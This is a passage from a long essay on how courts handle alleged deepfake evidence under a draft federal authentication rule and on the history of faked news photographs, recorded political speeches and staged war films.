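4. If the challenger has it, the side offering the recording must persuade the judge that the recording is more likely than not authentic. If it fails, the jury never sees or hears the item.

Suppose a landlord offers as evidence a voicemail in which a tenant threatens to burn the building down, and the landlord's assistant says she recognizes the tenant's voice. Under the present rule, her testimony is enough to admit the recording. Under the draft, if the tenant produced telephone records showing no call that day, her testimony would ordinarily not be enough because, according to the draft's explanatory note, a person with knowledge may sincerely mistake a deepfake for the real thing. A judge who saw a 40% chance that the voicemail was real would then have to exclude it.

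The landlord might do better to hand over his phone. Capra's memo quotes at length from an article by Lars Daniel, a forensic examiner, who finds the phone far more informative than the file alone. On a phone, a genuine photograph sits among thousands of others, with matching timestamps, file names and location records, and a threatening message should also appear in the messaging database and the backups. Daniel admits that a forger can use a phone to photograph a fake on a screen, which produces a new, genuine-looking photograph, although an experienced examiner can often spot traces of this.

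The draft covers only generative AI, so a fake made with actors or an editing program would still face the old, low standard. The committee chose the narrow term because a wider one might include automatic transcripts or footage that had merely been sharpened, and because Capra expects fakes from older kinds of AI to be easier to detect. Still, on a plain reading, a challenger who can prove that an event never happened may also have to give the judge some reason to think that AI, rather than an actor, produced the recording. That requirement seems odd, because the challenger is the person least likely to know how the fake was made.

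The draft does not directly address the *liar's dividend*, the advantage a person gains by calling a genuine recording fake because people know fakes exist. The note leaves this to judges' existing powers and gives two examples. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), an appeals court upheld a judge's refusal to let the defence show jurors how easy it is to fake a text message, since nothing connected the demonstration to the messages in the case. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a judgment for the defence was set aside after its lawyer had told the jury, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured".

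None of this is law. According to Furman, the committee's chair, its members decided in May 2026 that an amendment was not warranted for now because courts had faced few possible deepfakes. They chose to refine the draft and keep it ready. Capra had argued for publishing it at that meeting because rulemaking is slow. Even with approval in May, the rule could not have taken effect before December 2028, and a year's delay would move the earliest date to December 2029.

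The committee invited technical experts and lawyers to advise it at a symposium in October. According to *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, by Lawyers for Civil Justice, a group that speaks for corporate defendants and their lawyers, the symposium's purpose was to ask whether the draft was necessary at all, along with a companion draft, Rule 707, on evidence that everyone agrees is AI output. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Meta warned that deepfakes could challenge the courts. The warnings do not seem to have sped up the rulemaking. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the whole AI project, amid worries about burdens on litigators and about how to define AI. Federal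 judges therefore still decide deepfake disputes under the 1975 rule.

### Fifteen judges out of 931

The committee's main evidence that the problem is rare comes from a survey by the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts. On 15 January 2026 its researchers wrote to every federal district, magistrate and bankruptcy judge, and to the judges of two specialised courts. By the end of the month 931 judges, or 45%, had replied. Fifteen said that a litigant in one of their cases had challenged a photograph, video or audio recording as a deepfake.

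Ten of the fifteen had seen one such challenge in 2024 and 2025, one had seen two, and four had seen three or four. That makes 24 to 28 challenges in total. Most of the district and magistrate judges among them had encountered the issue only in civil cases.

The researchers asked for the names of the cases and could trace four, according to their report to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules. None of the four produced a ruling on whether a recording was fake. In a dispute between lawyers in New York, the expert report attacking the video arrived too late, so the court's order reveals little about how it would have judged the video. A criminal case in Illinois concerned a zoomed-in clip of footage that the jury had already seen. The documents in those two cases date from 2023 and 2022. In a third case, the researchers found no dispute about evidence on the docket.

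Judges who had never met a deepfake challenge were confident about how they would handle one. Of the 905 who answered, 82% would require the challenger to make some initial showing before they looked into it. Many would want at least some minimal evidence, such as an affidavit, while others would settle for an argument that went beyond speculation. Judges with experience were more evenly split: eight had required an initial showing and nine had not. (The nine and the eight include two judges who had skipped the question about whether they had faced a challenge.)

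The two groups also differed over changing the rules. Among judges who had never faced a challenge, 55% wanted an amendment, compared with five of the fifteen who had. Fifteen judges are too few to show that those who meet the problem find it manageable. If 55% of all judges favoured an amendment, a random sample of fifteen would include five or fewer supporters about one time in thirteen.

A more serious limitation is that the survey counts only objections, so it misses any fake that nobody questioned. The 25 or so challenges are compatible with no fakes at all or with thousands that went unnoticed. The fourth case that the researchers traced, *United States v. Hernandez*, involved a fabrication that was never challenged in court. An informant in Texas gave the federal government false audiovisual evidence, and an innocent person was indicted because of it. The government later asked the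 court to dismiss the case without explaining why on the docket, and no judge ever ruled on whether the material was authentic. The fabrication was revealed in open court only on 21 January 2026, when a judge sentenced the informant, who had pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice.

The researchers do not say that AI made the false evidence. Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, points out that nobody has established that it did, and that nothing in the public record suggests a forensic examination exposed the evidence as false. The committee heard of the case because one judge mentioned it in a survey reply. Draft Rule 901(c) would not have prevented the indictment, both because of the doubt about AI and because grand juries, which issue federal indictments, do not apply the rules on authentication.

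The survey also left out state judges, who handle most divorces, evictions and protective orders. The people in these cases often know each other's voices and faces, have years of recordings that could be used to make a fake, and cannot afford experts. Scott Schlegel, an appeals judge in Louisiana, told NBC News that his wife could clone his voice with free or cheap software, take a threatening message to any courthouse in the country, and come away with a restraining order. His example was hypothetical, but a judge who hears only one party and has minutes to decide would find it hard to catch such a fake.

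### Unsupported claims and one clumsy fake

In *State v. Amyda* (2026), the prosecution had a video of the defendant committing sexual abuse. He argued before and throughout the trial that it might be a deepfake. The Iowa Court of Appeals found no error in admitting the video, because circumstantial evidence tied it to the events, the defendant had pointed to nothing that supported his theory, and the judges saw no sign in the video itself that it was artificially created.

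The lack of visible flaws should not have counted for much, since a good deepfake has none either. The defendant's lack of evidence is a better reason. A guilty man facing a video of his crime is at least as likely to call it fake as an innocent man facing a forgery, so the claim alone is almost no help to a judge. The Iowa court treated the question as one of weight, so the defendant could still argue to the jury that the video was fake, and he did.

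The Ontario Court of Justice reasoned similarly in *R. v. Medow* (2025). It accepted that deepfake technology exists and is improving, but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage. The case appears in guidance released in October 2026 by the Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees the country's federally appointed judges. *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines* (Mach, 2026) describes the guidance as an updated document meant to help those judges with AI tools and deepfakes.

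The Canadian Judicial Council's guidance is not binding and creates no new law. Lee (2026), in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*, explains that it applies existing principles to the risks that a court will accept fake evidence or reject real evidence. Judges should decide a claim of fakery on the rest of the evidence, neither accepting it merely because the technology exists nor dismissing it without consideration. Canadian litigators expect more of both problems, according to Mach (2026), in *Deepfake evidence risks developing faster than Canada’s rules*. Ontario has gone further than the American federal courts. Its Civil Rules Committee has drafted rules that cover deepfakes, and Wilbur (2026), in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, reported that their text was due in November.

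New York's highest court reached the opposite conclusion in *Matter of M.S.*, decided by four votes to three in February 2026. The case concerned videos that appeared to show an adult having sex with a child. The lower courts had some evidence that the videos were genuine, since much of the footage matched the real home, including its furniture. The majority held that this was not enough, because a forger typically starts with real pictures of real places and changes only what he needs to. It also noted that a party who had previously had custody of the videos was good with technology.

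The majority's point about the furniture is sound. If a forger had pictures of the room, the furniture would match in a fake video as well as a real one, so the match doesn't show which one it is. But the majority had little reason to think this video was fake. Judge Singas, dissenting, objected that the ruling would force a party to answer any claim of "deepfake" with expert testimony, even if nothing supported the claim, and presented draft Rule 901(c) as a better approach. Judge Troutman asked how anyone could authenticate a video if circumstantial details no longer counted. The majority's approach puts people who have a genuine recording but no expert at a disadvantage, and in family court that may include the person trying to protect a child.

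In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a California housing dispute, the court caught a fabricated video of a witness, which the plaintiffs had submitted as Exhibit 6C. Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed the flat voice, the fuzzy face, and expressions that repeated every few seconds. She compared it with another video of the same witness that everyone accepted as real. The accent, pauses and gestures did not match, and in the suspect video the mouth was out of sync with the words. According to NBC News, the data attached to one of the plaintiffs' videos named an iPhone 6 as the camera, but their account of how they had made it required an iPhone 15 or later. In September 2025, Kolakowski found that two exhibits were deepfakes and dismissed the whole case as a penalty.

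Dismissal is a heavy penalty and may deter other litigants from submitting fake evidence. The fake in this case was easy to detect. Capra wrote in his memo to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules that the exhibit was apparently "one of the worst deepfakes ever". Kolakowski remained suspicious of other material from the plaintiffs but wrote that the court lacked the time, money and technical expertise to find out whether it was authentic.

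### Calibrated judgement or few challenges?

Calibrated judges would doubt a recording more when it was more likely to be forged. In most of these rulings, the judges' doubts at least moved in the right direction. The judges in Iowa and Ontario refused to doubt a recording on the basis of a slogan, and Kolakowski rejected one that had many flaws. In *DeMissie v. Ford*, a 2026 case in Nevada, a man who had fought with casino security claimed that deepfake software had inserted words he never spoke. He could point to a jolt of 2.44 seconds in the footage, which was more evidence than Amyda had. The police swore that their system could not add sound or pictures, the casino's expert vouched for its files, and the judge watched the footage before rejecting the claim.

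That case also shows that close scrutiny favours organisations with the staff or money to vouch for a recording. A police department has a systems administrator who can sign a declaration, and a casino can pay an analyst, but a tenant with a clip on an old phone has neither. If courts start asking for this sort of proof more often, they will put more trust in recordings from organisations that keep good records, whether or not those organisations are more honest.

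Some experts on the courts think the existing tools are enough. Riana Pfefferkorn argued this in *Deepfakes in the Courtroom* (2020), and Starling Lab (2026) reports that she still holds this view. Tech Policy Press' *The Ongoing Fight to Keep Evidence Intact* adds that attempts to exploit the liar's dividend in court have failed. That was broadly true of the American cases before *Matter of M.S.*, in which four judges excluded the videos based on little more than the possibility of forgery and one party's computer skills.

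The law professor Ed Cheng argues against a new rule in an essay that Capra's memo quotes. He says jurors trust video because convincing fakes used to be rare. If fakes become common, he expects jurors to learn this and eventually trust a recording only as much as they trust the person who presents it. That would return the courts to Wigmore's view, in which credibility depends entirely on the witness. Cheng adds that jurors already misjudge eyewitnesses, and the law copes by using cross-examination and experts.

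Capra replies that jurors would be fooled for years while they adjusted. He adds that adjusting their overall trust would not help them identify the fakes. If one video in five were fake and jurors gave every video an 80% chance of being real, they would be perfectly calibrated but would still believe the fakes as much as the genuine recordings. Courts need some way to tell the two apart in the case at hand, which is what an inquiry before trial is for.

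Requiring an initial showing works against people who claim without evidence that a recording is fake, as in most of the challenges on record. But it works just as much against an innocent person who faces an excellent forgery and has no telephone records, alibi or money for an expert. Erica Yew, a judge in California, worries that deepfakes could in practice leave defendants having to prove that they did not do what a video shows, even though no one has decided to shift the burden of proof.

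Judges have mostly been good at dismissing baseless claims, and at least one has spotted a bad fake. But the published rulings include no case in which a court identified a convincing deepfake, and no one can tell whether judges trust recordings the right amount without knowing how many of those they admitted were false. The committee chose to wait because there had been few challenges, but we would also expect few challenges if good fakes were going undetected. Yew told NBC News that she believes fabricated evidence is much more common than public reports suggest, and that she knows of no central place where courts can record the fakes they find.

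## How did newspapers make their photographs credible?

A newspaper reader has only the picture, the caption and an opinion of the paper to go on, whereas a judge can ask a witness to swear that a photograph is a fair likeness. For most of the nineteenth century, presses could not print photographs, so artists copied them onto woodblocks. Christopher Harris, in *The Evolution of Photojournalism*, dates the change to halftone printing to 1880 and Stephen Horgan's work at the New York Daily Graphic. Halftone printing broke a photograph into dots of different sizes, so that a press with only black ink could print what looked like greys.

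Printers in both the United States and Europe went on touching up pictures by hand, as they had with engravings, according to *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse*. The paper quotes Horgan, who wrote in 1884 that newspapers altered all photographs "to a greater or lesser degree" before printing them, because few came out of the camera with enough "spirit".

Photographs were also slow to reach the daily papers. In *I believe in faking* (2017), the journalism historian Andie Tucher describes them as nearly invisible there throughout the 1880s and 1890s and says that many readers and editors preferred engravings. Halftones looked grainy and murky, and a photographer could show only what was in front of the lens, while an artist could untangle the legs of a galloping horse. By 1897 the New York Herald no longer routinely sent an artist out with the reporter and expected its artists to work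 out from the story what the scene should look like.

### How "fake" became an insult

Reporters picked up the word "fake" in the mid-1880s from the theatre and the underworld, and cheerfully used it for small inventions that made a true story livelier. In 1887 the trade journal The Writer called this "not exactly lying". In its example, a professor had disgraced himself over a "washed-out blonde" of 23, and a reporter could describe her as a charming brunette of 16. An 1894 handbook recommended that reporters keep to the truth in essentials and use their imagination for the rest. George Grantham Bain, who later ran a syndicate that distributed news photographs, defended faking the same year, arguing that a society wedding might start less than an hour before the afternoon deadline.

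The fashion for boasting about invented details did not last. By the late 1890s, reporters on the more factual papers wanted to be seen as professionals, and such boasts no longer helped. Even Joseph Pulitzer's sensational New York World hung signs in its newsroom demanding accuracy. People also began to use the word "fake" for butter, wills and prizefights.

Photographers took up the word "faking" just as reporters were dropping it. In studios and among art photographers, it meant retouching. One speaker told the Photographers' Association of America in 1902 that he believed in faking, and the audience reportedly responded enthusiastically. C. H. Claudy, a Washington photographer, explained how he had rubbed down the "staring whiteness" of the snow in a winter scene to make it look more real. Edward Steichen went further, arguing in 1903 that every photograph was a fake from start to finish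 because the photographer's choices affected all of them.

News photographers, a new occupation around 1900, had to describe their work differently. Newspapers already had artists who were better at making attractive pictures. But photographers had to be where their subject was, while an artist could draw a rhinoceros without leaving home. Tucher shows how this old limitation of the camera became its selling point. Magazines celebrated men who had crawled into drains for a picture or carried their equipment up a cable of the Brooklyn Bridge. In 1900 a photographic annual announced that the camera does not lie, three years after the New-York Tribune had listed that saying among discredited ideas.

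The new profession also denounced fakers. Its trade journals exposed a paper that had printed a picture of the wrong city on fire, and another that had erased a crowd of onlookers from a photograph of the King of England inspecting a machine gun. A third had paid a young woman ten dollars to hang by the neck for a few seconds and pose as a suicide. The article that reported the staged suicide assured readers that the "better class of papers" never did such things. The journals chose extreme examples and mostly ignored the small improvements to skies that nearly everyone made.

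Most of Tucher's evidence comes from magazines, so it clearly shows what news photographers wanted the public to think of them. It shows less about how often they faked pictures after 1900 or whether readers noticed the campaign. Some of the campaigning was careless. In 1907, a writer ended his praise of the news photograph by quoting a popular novelist's remark that a photograph is truth "done by machinery". Tucher found what seems to be the original passage, in which the novelist was criticizing photographs for expressing much less than paintings.

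In a Cardiff University blog post, *Deepfakes and the History of Faked Photography* (2023), Habgood-Coote considers the American illustrated press of the 1880s and 1890s perhaps the best historical model of a world full of deepfakes. On his reading of Tucher, photographers argued about faking until they had a set of norms and a profession. If manipulated pictures destroyed trust in a medium, he argues, American readers would instead have become sceptical of newspaper photographs in general.

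That is a weaker test than it looks, because there was little trust in newspaper photographs for fakes to destroy. Daily papers printed few photographs in those decades, and many of their readers preferred drawings.

### The Graphic's composographs

The New York Evening Graphic, a 1920s tabloid, did very well for a while by making up its pictures. Its owner, Bernarr Macfadden, also published magazines about exercise and true confessions. In 1925 the Graphic covered the Rhinelander trial, in which a rich man sought to annul his marriage, claiming that his wife had hidden her Black ancestry. Her lawyer had her bare part of her body to the jury in a room where the court allowed no cameras.

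According to American Heritage's *The Rhinelander Trial*, the Graphic's editors responded by posing a group of people with a bare-backed model in a mock-up of the jury room. Artists then cut the heads of the judge, jurors, lawyers and husband out of other photographs and pasted them on. Eugène Appert had made his pictures of the Paris Commune in much the same way. The Graphic called the result a *composograph*, and its assistant art director, Harry Grogin, went on to make others from as many as twenty photographs. The most famous showed the dead film star Rudolph Valentino in heaven. American Heritage credits the Rhinelander picture with selling an extra 100,000 copies, but its 1982 article *What do you do if there’s no photographer around when Valentino meets* gives the same figure for the Valentino picture, so the figure may be newspaper folklore.

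Historians disagree about whether the Graphic was trying to deceive readers. Habgood-Coote writes that it presented composographs as genuine. According to American Heritage, the editors captioned them as composographs and claimed that this honoured the paper's slogan, "Nothing but the Truth". Frank Mallen, the Graphic's photo editor, insisted in a memoir that the pictures were meant to catch the eye and not to deceive, though he had an obvious motive to say so. Stepno, in *The Evening Graphic's Tabloid Reality*, describes a front page from March 1927 on which Valentino meets the singer Enrico Caruso in the afterlife, with a caption explaining that the paper had prepared the image from a psychic's description. No reader can have taken that for a real photograph. The jury room picture is a harder case, because the scene had really taken place and someone who skipped the caption could easily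 have taken the picture for a photograph of it.

Stepno spent months reading the Graphic, along with the trade magazine Editor & Publisher and other criticism from the period. He found that the uproar was mostly about nudity and bedroom scenes on the front page, and much less about manipulation. This counts against the view that news photographers had settled the matter before the First World War. Stepno suggests that the public may have got into the habit of trusting photographs only in the 1930s, from picture magazines such as Life, photographs sent by wire and then the work of war photographers. This is a guess, but it fits the reaction he found.

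The Graphic's composographs (faked composite photographs) did not drive readers away, and its circulation eventually reached 350,000. But advertisers were wary of the paper, perhaps as much because of its sexual content as its faked pictures. The Graphic gave up composographs in a late attempt to become respectable and went bankrupt in 1932.

### Moving a pyramid

Newsroom rules became stricter over the following decades. By the late 1980s most newspapers forbade retouching news photographs, and faking one was grounds for dismissal, according to Washington Journalism Review's *Photographs that lie* (1989). But by then large publishers had begun to buy computer systems, many of them made by Scitex, that turned photographs into data. The systems cost between $300,000 and $2 million, and publishers wanted them to lay out pages and send them to distant printing plants. Operators could also use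 them to *clone*, which meant copying the colour and texture of one part of a picture over another. They could remove a hiker from a view by copying nearby mountain over him.

National Geographic used the technique on its February 1982 cover. Gordon Gahan's picture of camels passing the pyramids at Giza was horizontal, so the magazine moved the pyramids closer together to fit its vertical cover. Gahan complained when he saw it, according to the Bronx Documentary Center. When a reader also complained, the editor, Wilbur Garrett, replied that the effect was the same as if the photographer had stepped a few feet to one side. But the pyramids stand hundreds of metres apart, so a few feet would barely have changed the gap. Garrett's better defence was to ask whether the camels had been there naturally or somebody had brought them for the picture, which is a fair question about many travel photographs.

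Other publications also altered photographs. The Orange County Register, in California, made the sky a smog-free blue in every outdoor picture in its prize-winning coverage of the 1984 Olympics. The Asbury Park Press, in New Jersey, covered a man in the middle of a news photograph with a copied section of wall, which led it to ban electronic tampering with news pictures. At the New York Times Magazine in 1983, a printing technician filled in a bare patch of hillside with shrubbery because he thought it looked nicer. The Times said it noticed only later. He did not belong to the profession that had renounced faking, and he may never have heard of its rules.

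### Forecasts of the end

In July 1985 the Whole Earth Review, a Californian magazine about tools and ideas, put faked flying saucers on its cover and declared that photographs were finished as evidence. Inside, Brand, Kelly and Kinney opened their article with an imaginary lawyer telling a judge that courts could no longer accept any photograph, because it might be fake. Loren Carpenter, who worked on computer images at Lucasfilm, advised readers not to trust a photograph "if anything rides on it".

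George Wedding, who ran photography at the Sacramento Bee, also warned in the late 1980s that photographs might stop serving as records of fact within three or four years. Ken Kobre, who taught photojournalism in San Francisco, expected a slower decline, in which each exposed fake would add a little doubt about all other photographs. Prices were falling, and by 1989 an $8,000 personal computer could run simple photo-editing software. Photoshop followed in 1990. Fineman points out in *Faking It* that nearly every manipulation associated with Photoshop could already be done in the darkroom. The program mainly reduced the skill and time required.

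When Wedding's deadline passed in about 1993, newspapers were still printing photographs as records of fact, and courts were still admitting them as evidence. In 2004, soldiers' digital snapshots of prisoners at Abu Ghraib, in Iraq, helped convict some of the soldiers who appeared in them. Kelly, one of the three writers, recalled in *The End of Video as Evidence of Anything* (2008) that this kind of alteration had been expensive and secretive in 1985. The new title applied the old prediction to video.

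The 1985 discussion ran under a headline predicting collapse, but it also contained a second forecast that proved much more accurate. Kelly wrote that people could no longer trust the medium and could "only trust the source", as they already did with text. He expected trust to move to institutions, with a few publications persuading readers that their pictures were unaltered, much as grocers sell apple juice as organic.

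Stewart Brand bet that within a year National Geographic would have to promise in its own pages never to edit the content of its photographs. The magazine did move in that direction. By 1989 its associate art director was telling the Washington Journalism Review that it would never again shift a wonder of the world. In *How We Spot Altered Pictures*, Goldberg (2016), the magazine's editor, admitted the fault to readers and described the "firestorm" that followed the altered cover. She also explained that, as a stricter check, photographers on assignment must hand over their raw files, which contain the data straight from the camera's sensor. Even so, the magazine had published a doctored picture from a contributor in 2010.

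Professional bodies wrote the same promise into their codes. In 1991 the National Press Photographers Association declared it wrong to alter the content of a photograph in any way that deceives the public. That rule still allowed altered pictures that readers weren't supposed to take literally, and magazines used the exception. Time's chief of operations had told Kelly in 1985 that the magazine did not doctor photographs and would not remove a birthmark from the Soviet leader's head. In June 1994 Time darkened the police photograph of O. J. Simpson, the former football star accused of two murders, and put it on its cover. Newsweek ran the same photograph unaltered that week, so anyone at a newsstand could compare the two. Critics accused Time of making a Black suspect look more sinister. Its managing editor said he had intended no racial message, and the magazine had credited the cover as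 a photo-illustration. The Graphic had relied on much the same defence, which works only if people read the credit.

### Two photographers who lost their jobs

Brian Walski was covering the invasion of Iraq for the Los Angeles Times in March 2003. Near Basra, he took a series of pictures of a British soldier gesturing to a crowd of civilians to take cover. The soldier looked better in one frame and a man carrying a child looked better in another, so Walski combined the two on his laptop and sent in the result. The Times printed it on the front page, and so did the Hartford Courant, which belonged to the same company.

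Someone at the Courant noticed that several people in the background appeared twice. The Times reached Walski by telephone in Iraq, and he admitted combining the pictures to improve the composition. The paper already had a rule against altering the content of news photographs. It dismissed him even though the soldier, the man and the child had all been there, and the composite misled readers far less than Gardner's relocated corpse at Gettysburg. It then published an editor's note beside the composite and both originals so that readers could see what he had done.

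The second case, a more serious deception, involved Adnan Hajj, a Lebanese freelance who sold pictures to the news agency Reuters during the 2006 war between Israel and Hezbollah. In August Reuters distributed his photograph of smoke over Beirut after an Israeli air raid. Bloggers, notably Charles Johnson of Little Green Footballs, pointed out that the same puffs of smoke repeated up the plume, as they do when someone clumsily uses the cloning tool in photo-editing software. Reuters withdrew the picture and stopped working with Hajj. Another blogger then examined his photograph of an Israeli jet and found that he had copied one flare to make three, and that the caption called them missiles. Hajj said he had only been trying to clean dust off the smoke picture.

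Reuters removed all 920 of his photographs from its database, although it had confirmed alterations in only two. It required senior editors to check pictures from the conflict and tightened its rules on what photographers could do in Photoshop. In January 2007 it reported that, after an investigation, it had also dismissed a senior picture editor, who was supposed to catch fakes.

The editors who first handled Walski's and Hajj's pictures didn't notice anything wrong. An employee of a sister paper caught Walski, and bloggers who thought the coverage was biased against Israel caught Hajj. Both men also left visible duplicates in their pictures. A photographer who cloned more carefully, or whose pictures angered nobody, might not have been caught.

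Harsh punishment can nevertheless make news photographs better evidence. In the earlier example of the official and the bribe, a video lost most of its value as evidence once a convincing fake became cheap. A staff photographer in 2003 could make a fake for almost nothing, but he risked his livelihood, and that risk partly replaced the deterrent of needing a $300,000 machine in 1985. Punishment deters only people who have a career to lose and think they might get caught, so it has little effect on someone who posts a picture of the same bridge from an anonymous account.

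The World Press Photo contest checks its finalists systematically, so it gives a better idea than scandals do of how many professionals break the rules. In 2015 it disqualified 20% of them, mostly for excessive changes made after the picture was taken. That was almost triple the previous year's number, according to The Intercept's *How Photography Can Destroy Reality* (2015). The organisers published a detailed code of ethics, but Tucher reports that 16% were still disqualified the following year. These entrants had a special reason to polish their work, and making a shadow too dark is much less serious than adding a missile that was never there. Still, even professionals who could expect a check broke the rules fairly often, or did not agree on what the rules were.

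### What the polls cannot measure

Since 1972 the polling company Gallup has asked Americans how much they trust newspapers, television and radio to report the news fully, accurately and fairly. In the 1970s between 68% and 72% answered "a great deal" or "a fair amount". According to Gallup's *Trust in Media at New Low of 28% in U.S.* (2025), that share fell from 53% in 1997 to 44% in 2004 and 28% in 2025. Saad's *U.S. Media Trust* (2026) reports a slight recovery to about a third in September 2026.

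These numbers do not show that digital forgery ruined trust in the news, because respondents were not asked about pictures. A person may distrust a newspaper for its politics, choice of stories or headlines and still believe that its front-page photograph of a flood is real.

The timing doesn't fit well either. Gallup didn't measure trust between the 1970s and 1997, so we can't tell from its data when any change happened in those two decades, which included the moved pyramid, the arrival of Photoshop and the Simpson cover. When Gallup resumed, Photoshop was seven years old and spreading quickly, yet trust stayed just above 50% for several years. It fell to 44% the year after Walski's dismissal, but by then the New York Times had also caught a reporter inventing stories, and much of the press had repeated false claims about Iraqi weapons.

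In the latest change, trust in the media rose from 8% to 22% among Republicans in a single year, while it slipped from 51% to 50% among Democrats (Fischer 2026, *Republicans' trust in media makes sharp comeback*). Both groups live with the same image generators, which did not get any worse that year, so these figures mostly measure something other than confidence in photographs.

### Norms or indifference?

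Habgood-Coote holds that professional norms made press photographs trustworthy. He draws on the philosopher Dominic Lopes, who thinks people still trust photographs because journalism and similar fields punish manipulation. The evidence so far also fits another explanation, that readers may never have relied on news photographs very much, so Photoshop could not have reduced their trust by much. Readers liked engravings in the 1890s and bought newspapers that printed composographs in the 1920s, and today most tell Gallup that they distrust the press.

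But readers complained to National Geographic about an altered photograph of a pyramid, which suggests that they were not indifferent. As Brand observed, the magazine sold pictures of things that were amazing but real, and a subscriber who stopped believing they were real had little reason to renew. People who bought the Graphic, by contrast, wanted help imagining a scene they had already read about. Readers can depend heavily on photographs for one purpose and hardly at all for another, and an average level of trust would hide that difference.

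One experiment also suggests that people had not become indifferent to photographs. Sacchi, Agnoli and Loftus (2007), in *Changing History*, showed 299 people in Italy real or altered photographs of well-known protests. One altered picture added riot police and a masked man to a peaceful march in Rome. People who saw it remembered the march as more violent than people who saw the original did, and they were less inclined to join a protest in future. The study measured memory rather than trust, and the pictures may have seemed reliable because a researcher provided them. But Photoshop had existed for seventeen years, and an altered photograph of a recent event in their own country still changed what people thought had happened.

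The norms clearly mattered to editors, who need some reason to print a picture from a war zone none of them has visited. It is much less certain that the norms preserved the public's trust, because nobody measured trust in news photographs before and after the rules became strict. Firing Walski may have reassured other journalists more than readers. The norms had little to do with why people believed the Abu Ghraib snapshots. The soldiers who took them had signed no code of ethics, and the pictures became convincing because investigators could identify the people in them and find witnesses.

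Professional standing can make a fake easier to pass off. In 2021, at a leading photojournalism festival in France, the photographer Jonas Bendiksen showed a project about a Macedonian town known for producing fake news. The people in his pictures were computer-generated. None of the experts objected, and Bendiksen eventually had to reveal the deception himself. VII Foundation's *Photojournalism in the Age of AI* records that the festival's founder was "flabbergasted". Bendiksen was a regular there, and the organisers had seen no reason to doubt him.

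## What happened when sound and film could be faked?

Exhibitors were faking sound within a year of Edison inventing the phonograph, at first in full view of their audiences. In St. Louis in May 1878, a showman told his audience that "we will have a mass-meeting" and performed one into the machine. He introduced a speaker, called for cheers and then changed his voice to heckle himself, while a cornet player supplied the music (Bauman and Feaster, 2004, *Oratorical Footing in a New Medium*). The recording he played back sounded like a rowdy political meeting. It can't have deceived the people in the room, who had watched him make it, but later customers did not see the recording session.

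### Bryan and McKinley on wax

During the 1896 presidential election, the United States Phonograph Company sold wax cylinders of speeches by the Democrat William Jennings Bryan and the Republican William McKinley. Neither man had recorded them. The voice was probably that of Len Spencer, a studio performer. The company's catalogue listed McKinley's speech "as delivered by the distinguished Republican Nominee at Canton", and every entry promised applause and "No Announcement". Records of the time usually opened with a voice giving the title, the performer and the company. Leaving this out made the cylinder sound more like a live meeting and let the company avoid naming the performer. Bauman and Feaster call the wording ambiguous, but it seems more misleading than that.

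The company had practical reasons for using an actor. Spellman and Forren (2023) explain in *Canned Speech* that a speaker had to talk forcefully into the end of a horn, so the machine could not record a candidate on a platform. Nobody could yet mould copies in bulk, so somebody had to give the speech again to make more cylinders. In October 1896 the Chicago Chronicle reported that an actor was repeating stirring passages from Bryan all day, while a hired crowd with its own captain cheered.

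Churches and political clubs nevertheless promoted the cylinders as a chance to hear the candidates. An Oregon newspaper promised "the actual tones" of Bryan's voice, but under the headline "Who Made It", which Spellman and Forren read as a hint of doubt. At one Chicago shop, customers spent about $40 a day, a nickel at a time, listening to the two candidates.

Spellman and Forren conclude that most Americans either did not realise they were hearing an imitator or did not care. Advertisements and takings don't show which. Many people had no way to notice. One writer that year estimated that only a small fraction of voters had ever seen or heard the leading politicians. The actor was also reciting passages from speeches the candidates had given, so a customer who wanted to know Bryan's views on silver would have learned them more or less correctly.

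By 1908 Bryan and his Republican opponent, William Howard Taft, were making their own records, and dealers advertised them as genuine. One dealer in Kentucky complained that newspapers printed conflicting reports of Bryan's speeches, "but you can know for certain by hearing these records made by Bryan himself". Bryan normally strode about and threw out his arms when he spoke, but he had to stand still and hold his voice down for the recording horn. The results were flat, and listeners who wanted a record that sounded like Bryan on a platform might have preferred the imitator's.

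Genuine sound and film could also give a false impression when combined. When the newspaper owner William Randolph Hearst ran for governor of New York in 1906, his agents toured villages with a phonograph recording of a speech and a film of him speaking at a county fair. He had recorded the speech in a city studio, but spectators heard and saw what seemed to be one event.

The record trade also sold imitations more openly. After President McKinley's assassination in 1901, the Victor company recorded performers reciting portions of his last speech. The discography in UC Santa Barbara Library's *William McKinley* credits the recitations to William Hooley and, in 1903, to Len Spencer.

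### The naval battles of 1898

The United States went to war with Spain over Cuba in April 1898, when projected film was about two years old. Audiences wanted to see battles, but *Early Cinema and the Spanish-American War* reports that nobody filmed the fighting in Cuba. Combat was hard to film because troops now fired from cover at long range and equipment could be heavy. One cameraman's machine ran on more than two thousand pounds of batteries.

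The cheapest way to fake a film was to change its title. After the battleship Maine blew up in Havana harbour in February 1898, the Biograph company took its film of two other battleships, the Iowa and the Massachusetts, and renamed it *Battleships "Maine" and "Iowa"*. According to *Commercial Warfare and the Spanish-American War*, a film history chapter, a Chicago audience shouted for fifteen minutes in response.

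Albert Smith and J. Stuart Blackton of the Vitagraph company staged a naval battle on a table. According to Smith's memoir, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *The Early History of Faking War on Film*, they cut ships out of photographs, nailed them to strips of wood and stood them in an inch of water. They pulled the ships with thread and set off pinches of gunpowder, while Blackton's wife smoked a cigarette and an office boy smoked a cigar to make the haze. Smith called the film *The Battle of Santiago Bay*, but he probably misremembered, because the firm's account books show that it bought gunpowder, film and two naval books on 19 May, more than six weeks before that battle. The timing fits the American victory at Manila Bay on 1 May.

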